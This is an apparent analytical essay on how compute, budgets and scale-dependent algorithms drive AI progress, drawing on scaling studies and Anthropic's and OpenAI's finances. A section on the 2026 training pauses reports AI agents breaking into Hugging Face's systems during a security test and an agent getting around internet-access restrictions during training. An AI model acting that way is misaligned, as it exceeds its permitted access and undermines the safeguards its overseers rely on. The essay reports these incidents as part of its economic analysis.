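Some evidence comes from scales between the experiments and the frontier. At the compute of leading models in 2017, the revised paper puts the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at 77×, down from 91× in the first version. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60× for the same change. Jack Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extending the 4.2× yearly trend back from 2023 puts the 2017 frontier at only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so Sanderson's estimate is lower even though it applies at more compute.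 All three results support a large advantage for the Transformer, above the 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but they also suggest that the fitted line may rise too steeply.

Gundlach and colleagues reply that many of the innovations they tested came from papers whose experiments were at similar or only slightly larger scales. They also compared their Transformer exponent of 0.094 with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Tomer Porian and colleagues found in a 2024 study, which used the same tokenizer and slightly different data. The close match is good evidence that they trained the Transformers properly, but it doesn't help much with the LSTM's exponent, for which they found very little earlier work.

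The history of the Chinchilla rule is also a reason for caution. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to his use of small models and partly to his leaving out embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts tokens into numbers. Gundlach and colleagues counted every operation, so they didn't repeat the omission. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 32, their smallest models had about 1.6 million embedding parameters, nearly all the parameters in the model. Even in their largest Transformer, the table made up over 40% of the parameters. Models like these may be a poor guide to ones in which almost all the parameters are outside the table.

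### Progress depends on the point of comparison

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last as the frontier advances. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM. The same models show no efficiency growth relative to a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× efficiency gain.

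The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then increase compute without changing the algorithm. Efficiency relative to the LSTM still rises tenfold in seven years, or 39% a year.

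It is less obvious that Ho and colleagues' regression would record this as progress. If all the models after 2018 lay on one Transformer line, two models with equal compute but different dates would have the same loss, and the regression would attribute no improvement to the date. But the preferred equation used the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. If the LSTMs in the data pull those exponents below the Transformer's true values, large recent models will perform better than the equation predicts from their size, and the regression will attribute the difference to their later dates. Ho and colleagues' comparison of equations couldn't rule this out.

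Ho largely accepts the criticism. In his post for Epoch AI, he concludes that nearly all existing estimates of software progress, including his own, were misleading. Some of the progress that researchers attributed to a steady stream of new algorithms could have come from a few older ones whose benefits grew with scale.

A forecaster who combines the Transformer's steeper scaling exponent with an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs would count the Transformer's advantage twice. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and the Transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM scales as compute to the power 0.39. Measured efficiency then grows 5^0.39, or about 1.9×, a year with no new methods, and effective compute in LSTM terms grows about 9.4×. In Transformer terms, effective compute grows 5× a year and efficiency does not grow. Both descriptions imply the same future losses if each is used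 with the scaling exponent of its own architecture.

If compute stopped growing, the 1.9× would disappear immediately, not gradually as in the research models. Because the link is direct, a jump in training compute would also, in the same period, raise efficiency measured against an old reference.

### Progress with compute held fixed

Measuring algorithmic progress at fixed compute removes the part that comes from scaling up. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares an efficiency gain of 21,400× along the compute frontier from 2017 to 2025 with a gain of 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months along the frontier and about every 13 months at fixed compute. On this calculation, growth in compute accounts for about half of the rate measured along the frontier.

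The 13-month figure still makes recent progress look faster than it was. Nearly all of the 155× gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which developers did once, near the start of the period. Without that change, the doubling time is far longer. The figure also depends on the choice of 10¹⁸ FLOP, because the same change produces a smaller gain in smaller runs and a larger one in larger runs.

One passage in the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a much lower figure, 20× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and concludes that algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, which would gain 32× in ten years under Moore's law. But the same version measures a 26× gain from the Transformer alone at a lower level of compute, which is hard to reconcile with 20×. If Forethought's figure of 155× is right, algorithms improved faster than hardware even at fixed compute, although mainly through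 a single invention.

A more practical check is to measure how far the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one way to break down the fall: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from code that uses the hardware better and 8× from better data. None of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

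On that division, better learning algorithms improved efficiency by only 26% a year. But the writer guessed at the division to check whether the total was plausible, and other divisions would fit the same 600× equally well. The 600× figure is also hard to reconcile with the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss that Cunningham and colleagues report. Combined with cheaper hardware, that fall should have cut the cost by much more than 600×.

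### Who benefits, and who can find the next one

If gains grow with scale, developers with the most compute benefit most from new algorithms. In the paper's reconstruction, the same innovations give frontier developers gains in the thousands and small developers gains of less than 100×.

Large developers may also have an advantage in finding such innovations. A method that looks unremarkable in a small trial may be very valuable in a large run, and some methods might even do worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher limited to small trials would discard them. Forethought adds that good ideas need less careful execution to show their value at large scale. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a clumsy version might have been only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but anyone who tried it at large scale would have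 noticed the improvement.

Forethought draws two opposite conclusions about future progress at fixed compute. The first is that forecasters should expect less of it, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than they thought. The second is that each new level of compute may make different algorithms worthwhile, so the gains available at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP may bear little relation to those at 10¹⁸. The first conclusion follows directly from the data, while the second mostly widens the uncertainty.

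One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, models below the cap would improve more slowly, and a cap could work for longer without restrictions on research.

### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

The conclusion depends heavily on how well Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. Researchers similarly long thought that the optimiser SGD was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until *Is Your Batch Size the Problem?* (Teodora Srećković and colleagues, 2025) found only a small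 difference with the right settings.

A setting that improved the LSTM equally at every size would shrink the Transformer's gain over it, but the gain would still grow with scale as before. To remove the scale dependence, better settings would have to help larger LSTMs more. Depth might be one such setting, because the Transformers gained layers as they became wider while the LSTMs always had a single layer. Another might be how far back the training signal travelled, which was 32 tokens at a time in the LSTMs, although both designs worked on passages of 128 tokens.

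Gundlach and colleagues reasonably address several of these points. They put as much effort into tuning the LSTM's learning rate as the Transformers'. They tried two layers at the smallest and largest sizes and found that one layer worked noticeably better. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. This cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They didn't test LSTM designs from after 2018, but an earlier study had found little benefit from the variants then available. These checks make it less likely that the LSTMs were badly trained at the sizes tested, but they can't show how well the best LSTM would perform with a million times as much compute.

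### What the experiments left out

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, because some text is easier to predict, which makes loss hard to compare across datasets. They relied instead on *DataComp-LM* (Jeffrey Li and colleagues, 2024), which reports a tenfold efficiency gain for its own dataset, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better data could also change the scaling exponent, in which case a fixed 3× gain would be wrong at large scale. They measured progress in predicting text, so their totals omit later training that improves a model's answers or reasoning without improving its predictions of text.

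The paper's experiments also covered only some of the algorithms that developers have adopted. If the revised figures for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are correct, and the remaining gain from 3,360× to 22,000× came from innovations that help equally at every scale, the scale-dependent share would fall from 88% to 72%. Omissions of that size would weaken the paper's claim without overturning it. An error in the LSTM's exponent could weaken it much more.

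Even if the historical account is right, it rests on only two large changes. In *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader inferred that algorithms would deliver little without more compute, since no other change had mattered much. Another replied that nobody knows what a third such change would do. Two cases are enough to show that scale-dependent innovations can account for most of a decade's measured progress, but they give almost no information about how often such innovations occur.

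## The view that investment moves compute, talent and data together

Even if every algorithm helped equally at all scales, compute and algorithmic efficiency could still rise together, because developers pay for both from one budget. A company that raises more money can rent more chips, run more experiments, hire more researchers and buy more data. On this view, investment is a common cause of several trends that forecasters often treat as separate. These inputs do not always move together, however, because developers can hire researchers much faster than they can build data centres, and they often shift money from one input to another.

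### How developers divide the money

Epoch AI based its estimate of about $5 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 on press reports of documents OpenAI had given investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

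The cost of the final training runs is less certain. Most of it was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These estimates give a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be only about a quarter of the total spent on R&D compute, so most of the money went to experiments and other research aimed at finding better algorithms and data.

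The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied had far smaller R&D compute budgets, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what works instead of discovering it. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that expectation, but it falls to about 12% without the company's Hailuo video models, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. The share spent on final runs seems fairly similar across companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 20 or more. If it stays stable as a company grows, a larger budget will raise training and experimental compute together.

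Researchers' pay is the other large cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That estimate describes models from before the recent growth in spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before listing its shares, allows a newer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to divide up the company's compute bill:

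| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14× |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

The bottom row is the outlet's estimate of the compute spending left after serving paying customers and free users. It rose from about half of the compute bill to two-thirds.

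The same figures give an upper limit on pay. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $10.8 billion. It still made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its other costs came to about $11.4 billion. At least $5.9 billion of that was compute for training, research and internal use, which leaves at most $5.5 billion for researchers' pay, purchased data and administration combined. Compute therefore cost more than people and data together, though the figures are compatible with a salary share of about a third.

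Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. The best information concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This training requires environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of grading the results. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that more than 35 companies now sell them. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spends on compute.

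Expert contractors, who write tasks and grade answers, cost much more. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, a large supplier, at close to $1 billion, without naming a source. Scale AI, once the main supplier, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. These sums come from many customers, so any one developer probably spends much less on data than on compute. But a developer that buys more environments also needs more chips to use them, because a model makes many attempts at each task, and harder tasks take more attempts.

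Spending shares also give a rough measure of how much each input matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimises its costs, an input's share of the research budget equals its elasticity, so if compute takes half the budget, its elasticity is 0.5. This is because if another dollar of compute produced more research than another dollar of salaries, the developer would move money to compute until the two were equal. This assumes developers can buy as many chips as they want. Anthropic's filing describes a persistent shortage, so compute may matter more to its research than its share of spending suggests.

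### From revenue to the next budget

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Anthropic's accounts show the first step. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier.

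Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year before, but its compute bill was only four times as large, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The company earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It links this change to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Chips in use in mid-2026 therefore reflected what Anthropic expected in early 2025, and any chips it ordered because of its 2026 revenue would mostly arrive in 2027 or later.

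Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Most of that is for computing, and about half is due through 2030. Other tallies come to around $800 billion because they count the contracts differently. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

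Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that tripling training compute adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho, Denain and colleagues' benchmark method. By a rough calculation, this loop would accelerate without help from algorithms or outside investors only if those 7 points raised spending on compute at least threefold.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. Over a roughly similar period, the company's half-yearly revenue rose 14-fold and its compute spending 3.8-fold. If better models caused all of that growth, a 7-point gain would raise revenue about 3.2-fold but compute spending only about 1.8-fold. Revenue just passes the test, while actual compute spending falls well short. The revenue figure also overstates the effect of better models, because some growth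 came from customers catching up with what older models could already do. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth for AI companies generally at about 3× a year and treat Anthropic as an outlier.

So far, investors have supplied more of the money than customers have. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Revenue matters partly because it changes what investors expect. Some investors are also suppliers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. A loss of confidence in AI could reduce both the money developers can raise and the number of data centres their suppliers are willing to build.

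But in the short term, extra investment may raise some inputs and leave compute almost unchanged. A developer with $131 billion in cash can still have too few chips. Another $10 billion would have brought Anthropic little extra compute in the first half of 2026, though it could have used the money to hire people or buy data.

Revenue growth also depends on competitors. Mowshowitz reports, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second quarter, when it had risen about 2.5-fold. He attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker than OpenAI's. When customers switch to a rival, the loop strengthens at the rival and weakens at the company they left, so revenue and investment will vary more at a single developer than across the industry.

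### A model in which R&D compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the link between budgets and progress to forecast AI capability, which it measures by time horizon, a metric from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI system has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

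The model starts with the assumption that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. F can be any smooth function. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Writing g for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm, the equation becomes

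g(Y) = γ · [g(C) + g(A)]

In the research equation described earlier, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute, E. Substituting this for g(A) gives

g(Y) = γ · [g(C) + (λ/β) · g(E)]

If training and experimental compute stay in proportion, both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, R. The result is then very simple:

g(Y) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g(R)

If the growth rate of R&D compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, but only if γ is constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that it is, because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. A constant γ means that F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

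They estimate γ at 0.454 and, from earlier work on OpenAI, λ/β at about 0.95. This gives 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so doubling R&D compute should eventually multiply the time horizon by about 1.85. This fits OpenAI's record reasonably well, since its R&D compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

#### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR usually does.

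On logarithmic axes, the results lay close to straight lines with similar slopes. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, leaving the biggest ones with too little data for their size. After a correction based on the Chinchilla formula, the single slope explained 95%.

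Some flattening remained. A curve in which γ falls with rising compute explained 97%, which suggests that returns may diminish. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

These fits support the model's claim that more training compute lengthens the time horizon in a regular way. They do not test its assumption that experimental compute causes algorithmic progress, because algorithms hardly vary within a family. The same steady growth in compute and capability would appear if investment had separately paid for chips and for the researchers who improved the algorithms.

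The framework can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. The part of horizon growth that training compute doesn't explain implies that efficiency grew about 3.5× a year (95% interval: about 1.9× to 37×). Unlike estimates from text prediction, this one includes the later stages of training.

#### Projected delays

To project future compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the forecast's last year. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

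The slowdown delays distant milestones most. If growth halves, the remaining wait for any milestone doubles, so a milestone one year away is delayed by one year and one five years away by five. In the main projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, which systems reach later for tasks of any given length, the delay is seven years. If γ falls as compute grows, even the one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

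#### Adding researchers

A variant of the model includes human labour, L. Research effort becomes E^(1−α) · L^α, where α is the weight on labour. Earlier estimates of α for OpenAI were about 0.67, and the company's staff were growing about 1.6× a year. If compute growth halves and staff growth doesn't change, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still raises capability directly, and because compute was growing much faster than staff.

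If the same fall in investment slows hiring as much as it slows compute, the result returns to 50%. In this model, a shortage of chips would therefore have nearly the same effect as a shortage of money. The small difference depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing compute, which is central to the view that software can advance while compute stands still.

#### What has changed since the forecast

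OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If operations per dollar improve by 1.49× a year, as Epoch estimates, the compute OpenAI can use will grow about 4.5× in a year. That is faster than the 3.3× a year implied by a seven-month doubling time. The forecast has growth slowing only around 2028, so this doesn't contradict it. The $50 billion also includes the compute used to serve customers.

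Anthropic's contracts provide a separate check on growth after 2026. Suppose the company spends $30 billion on compute in 2026, in line with its first three quarters, and a further $450 billion by the end of 2030, about half of its commitments. Its spending would then have to grow only about 1.6× a year. With cheaper chips, its compute might grow 2.4× a year, still well below recent growth. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, so these rates are minimums, but even $900 billion of commitments doesn't guarantee that compute will keep growing at its present pace.

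Time horizons have also grown faster than the forecast's starting trend. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. If horizon growth is still proportional to compute growth, R&D compute would have to grow about 7× a year instead of 3.3×. OpenAI's planned growth is too slow for that. Anthropic's research compute may have grown fast enough, since a 4.9-fold rise in spending would buy about 7.3 times as many operations at Epoch's rate of improvement. Alternatively, algorithms may have begun to improve faster than one would predict from experimental compute alone.

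### When the inputs move apart

The inputs to AI grow at different rates, so investment does not move them all equally. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint. Since its revenue grew 13-fold, its staff must have grown about 2.8-fold, compared with a 4.9-fold rise in spending on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading developers grow 2× to 3× a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year.

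These differences don't rule out a common cause. A rise in investment could increase compute by a large percentage and staff by a smaller one. To test this properly, researchers would need to check whether hiring and compute are both unusually high in the same years. That requires several years of research budgets from the same companies, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no such series exists for total R&D spending.

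In the labour variant, faster hiring weakens the link between compute growth and horizon growth, but compute growth still dominates. If R&D compute grows 5× a year and staff 1.6×, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 44%, close to the published 45%. If staff grows 2.8× a year, the cut is 38%. But Anthropic's spending suggests that the weight on labour is at most about a half, lower than the 0.67 estimated for OpenAI. A weight of a half raises the cut from 38% to about 41%.

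#### Money takes longer to become compute

A developer can hire researchers or buy training environments within months. Chips take longer, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If a developer's computing needs grow fourfold a year and it orders 12 to 18 months ahead, it must order four to eight times the capacity it currently uses. If its forecast is wrong, it will have too few or too many chips, regardless of its budget at that point.

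Planned data centres may also never be built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Such cancellations limit compute without directly limiting pay or purchases of data.

Renting existing data centres is quicker than building new ones. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which expanded its own data centres rapidly, now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. But until suppliers build more, a jump in one developer's compute must come from another user's share. AI companies could still grow this way for a while, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's estimates. After that, further growth would require faster construction, and annual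 capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion.

A jump in investment may therefore increase staff and data in one year and training compute a year or two later. An analyst who looks for increases in the same year would miss the connection, but might find it by using three-year periods.

#### Developers change what they use compute for

Developers can also move compute between uses while the budget grows. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI kept the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months and improved it through reinforcement learning and other post-training. Someone looking only at training runs would have thought OpenAI was cutting its spending.

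This change breaks the assumption that training and experimental compute stay in proportion. Suppose that, at constant chip prices, spending on final training runs had stayed at $0.5 billion while spending on other R&D compute grew from $4.5 billion to $8.5 billion. With separate growth rates for the two, the model predicts that effective compute would eventually rise about 1.8-fold. The simplified version, which uses only total R&D compute, predicts a 3.1-fold rise.

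Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that such errors are small if the two kinds of compute grow at similar rates, or if a developer divides its compute according to the returns on each. With λ/β at 0.95, the second condition would require spending about half of R&D compute on final runs. OpenAI spent about a tenth, so the simplified result depends almost entirely on the two kinds of compute growing at similar rates.

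Because final training runs use such a small share of R&D compute, a developer can enlarge them sharply without investing more or cutting experiments much. Raising their share from 10% to 20% doubles training compute and reduces other R&D compute by only 11%. If the developer instead cut experiments by 11% and spent the money on salaries or data, its total research spending would barely change.

AI tools have begun to use chips that labs also need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute doesn't grow fast enough, running more coding assistants leaves fewer chips for testing the ideas they produce.

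### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also stop using compute they have already paid for. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning meant for deployed models and lasted two weeks, while the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

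If training compute grows 5× a year, a two-week delay leaves the annual series 6% below trend, which is too small to count as a downward jump. A three-month delay would leave it 33% below.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool-using work with the company's most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had already restarted the run it held back in August.

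Pauses like these reduce several inputs at once. Training runs stop, researchers lose the results of experiments, and models generate less data from their attempts at tasks. But safety concerns cause these pauses, not a lack of money, and spending continues. Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, so a long pause could sharply reduce training compute without changing spending much. Staff can also work on safeguards or on smaller models that the pause doesn't cover.

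Whether such a shock spreads across the industry depends on how developers respond to one another. Similar security failures led OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back training within weeks of each other, although neither stopped all development. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. If one company pauses alone, its customers may move to competitors, giving them more money for chips and offsetting the pause. An agreement to slow down together would remove that offset and reduce training at all participating companies at the same time.

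## The view that software can advance while compute stands still

The training pauses of 2026 held back both compute and research. Some researchers expect a different situation, in which the stock of chips stays the same but AI systems take over AI research and do far more of it than human staff could. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of 2023, argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that algorithms might then improve faster and faster without new hardware, which he calls a software intelligence explosion.

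The argument starts from a feedback loop. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the size of a developer's research staff depends on how many copies the developer's chips can run. If a new algorithm halves the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and the larger staff finds the next improvement sooner. Later systems may also think faster and choose better experiments. But ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the automated staff grows fast enough to compensate.

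The main objection is that AI research is experimental. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new method will work, so they train models to find out, and training takes compute. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might have too little compute to test more than a few of their ideas.

### How easily labour can replace compute

The force of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. A high σ means that either input can easily replace the other. The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

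Q = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Q is research output, L is labour (human or automated), E is experimental compute and α is the weight on labour. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes E^(1−α) · L^α, the version Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used.

Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. The sum in brackets is half of 1/100 plus half of 1, or 0.505, and its inverse is 1.98, so a hundred times the labour only about doubles research output. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½. The sum is then half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5, and its square is 30.25, so output rises about thirtyfold.

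| Elasticity σ | Output with 100× labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is below 1, research output has a ceiling, however much labour is added. Epoch AI critics of the explosion scenario cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing that put this elasticity at 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is now, and would slow again as ideas became harder to find. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2× and 100×.

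He thinks the elasticity in AI research is higher, most likely between 0.83 and 1. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Abundant labour could also design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early, so he finds a ceiling below 10× implausible. This is a weak way to estimate the elasticity, because it starts from a judgement about how fast research could go, which is the point in dispute.

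Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back an explosion until its late stages, though his preferred range of elasticities allows for it to happen sooner. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives 32 times the research output at an elasticity of 1 but only 10 times at 0.83.

The Forethought note puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least five powers of ten in under a year, without more hardware. If software now improves 3× to 10× a year, such a rise would be five to ten times the present pace.

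### Whether better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the elasticity means for growth. They used the same research equation as before, with Q in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · Q^λ

As before, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If automated researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, L eventually grows in proportion to A. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on σ:

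| Elasticity σ | Growth of research output Q | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | stops at a ceiling | β < 0 |
| 1 | in proportion to A^α | αλ/β > 1 |
| Above 1 | in proportion to A | λ/β > 1 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

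Even an elasticity of exactly 1, which Davidson's earlier work assumed, doesn't guarantee an explosion. Tadepalli lists published estimates of λ/β, including Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central figure of 1.89 for language models. Anthropic's spending suggested a weight on labour of at most about a half. Multiplying the two gives at most about 0.94, just below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

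Davidson's reply would make the elasticity irrelevant. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the experiments don't require more capable models than before. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs in the production function doubles its output at any elasticity, so the condition is again λ/β > 1.

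Better algorithms don't let researchers run more experiments on fixed hardware if they have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs. The largest run becomes more capable but uses as much compute as before, so even a trial at 1% of its size takes the same amount of compute as it used to.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier trials are essential to algorithmic progress, because progress has not slowed noticeably even though the number of such trials that the world's AI chips could run has been falling. The stock of chips grows about 3.3× a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5×, so the number of frontier-sized runs the whole stock could perform falls by about a third each year. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if many gains grow with scale, measured efficiency keeps rising as developers put more compute into older methods,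 even if researchers are discovering less.

### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). Their regressions use 27 yearly observations, two more than those date ranges cover.

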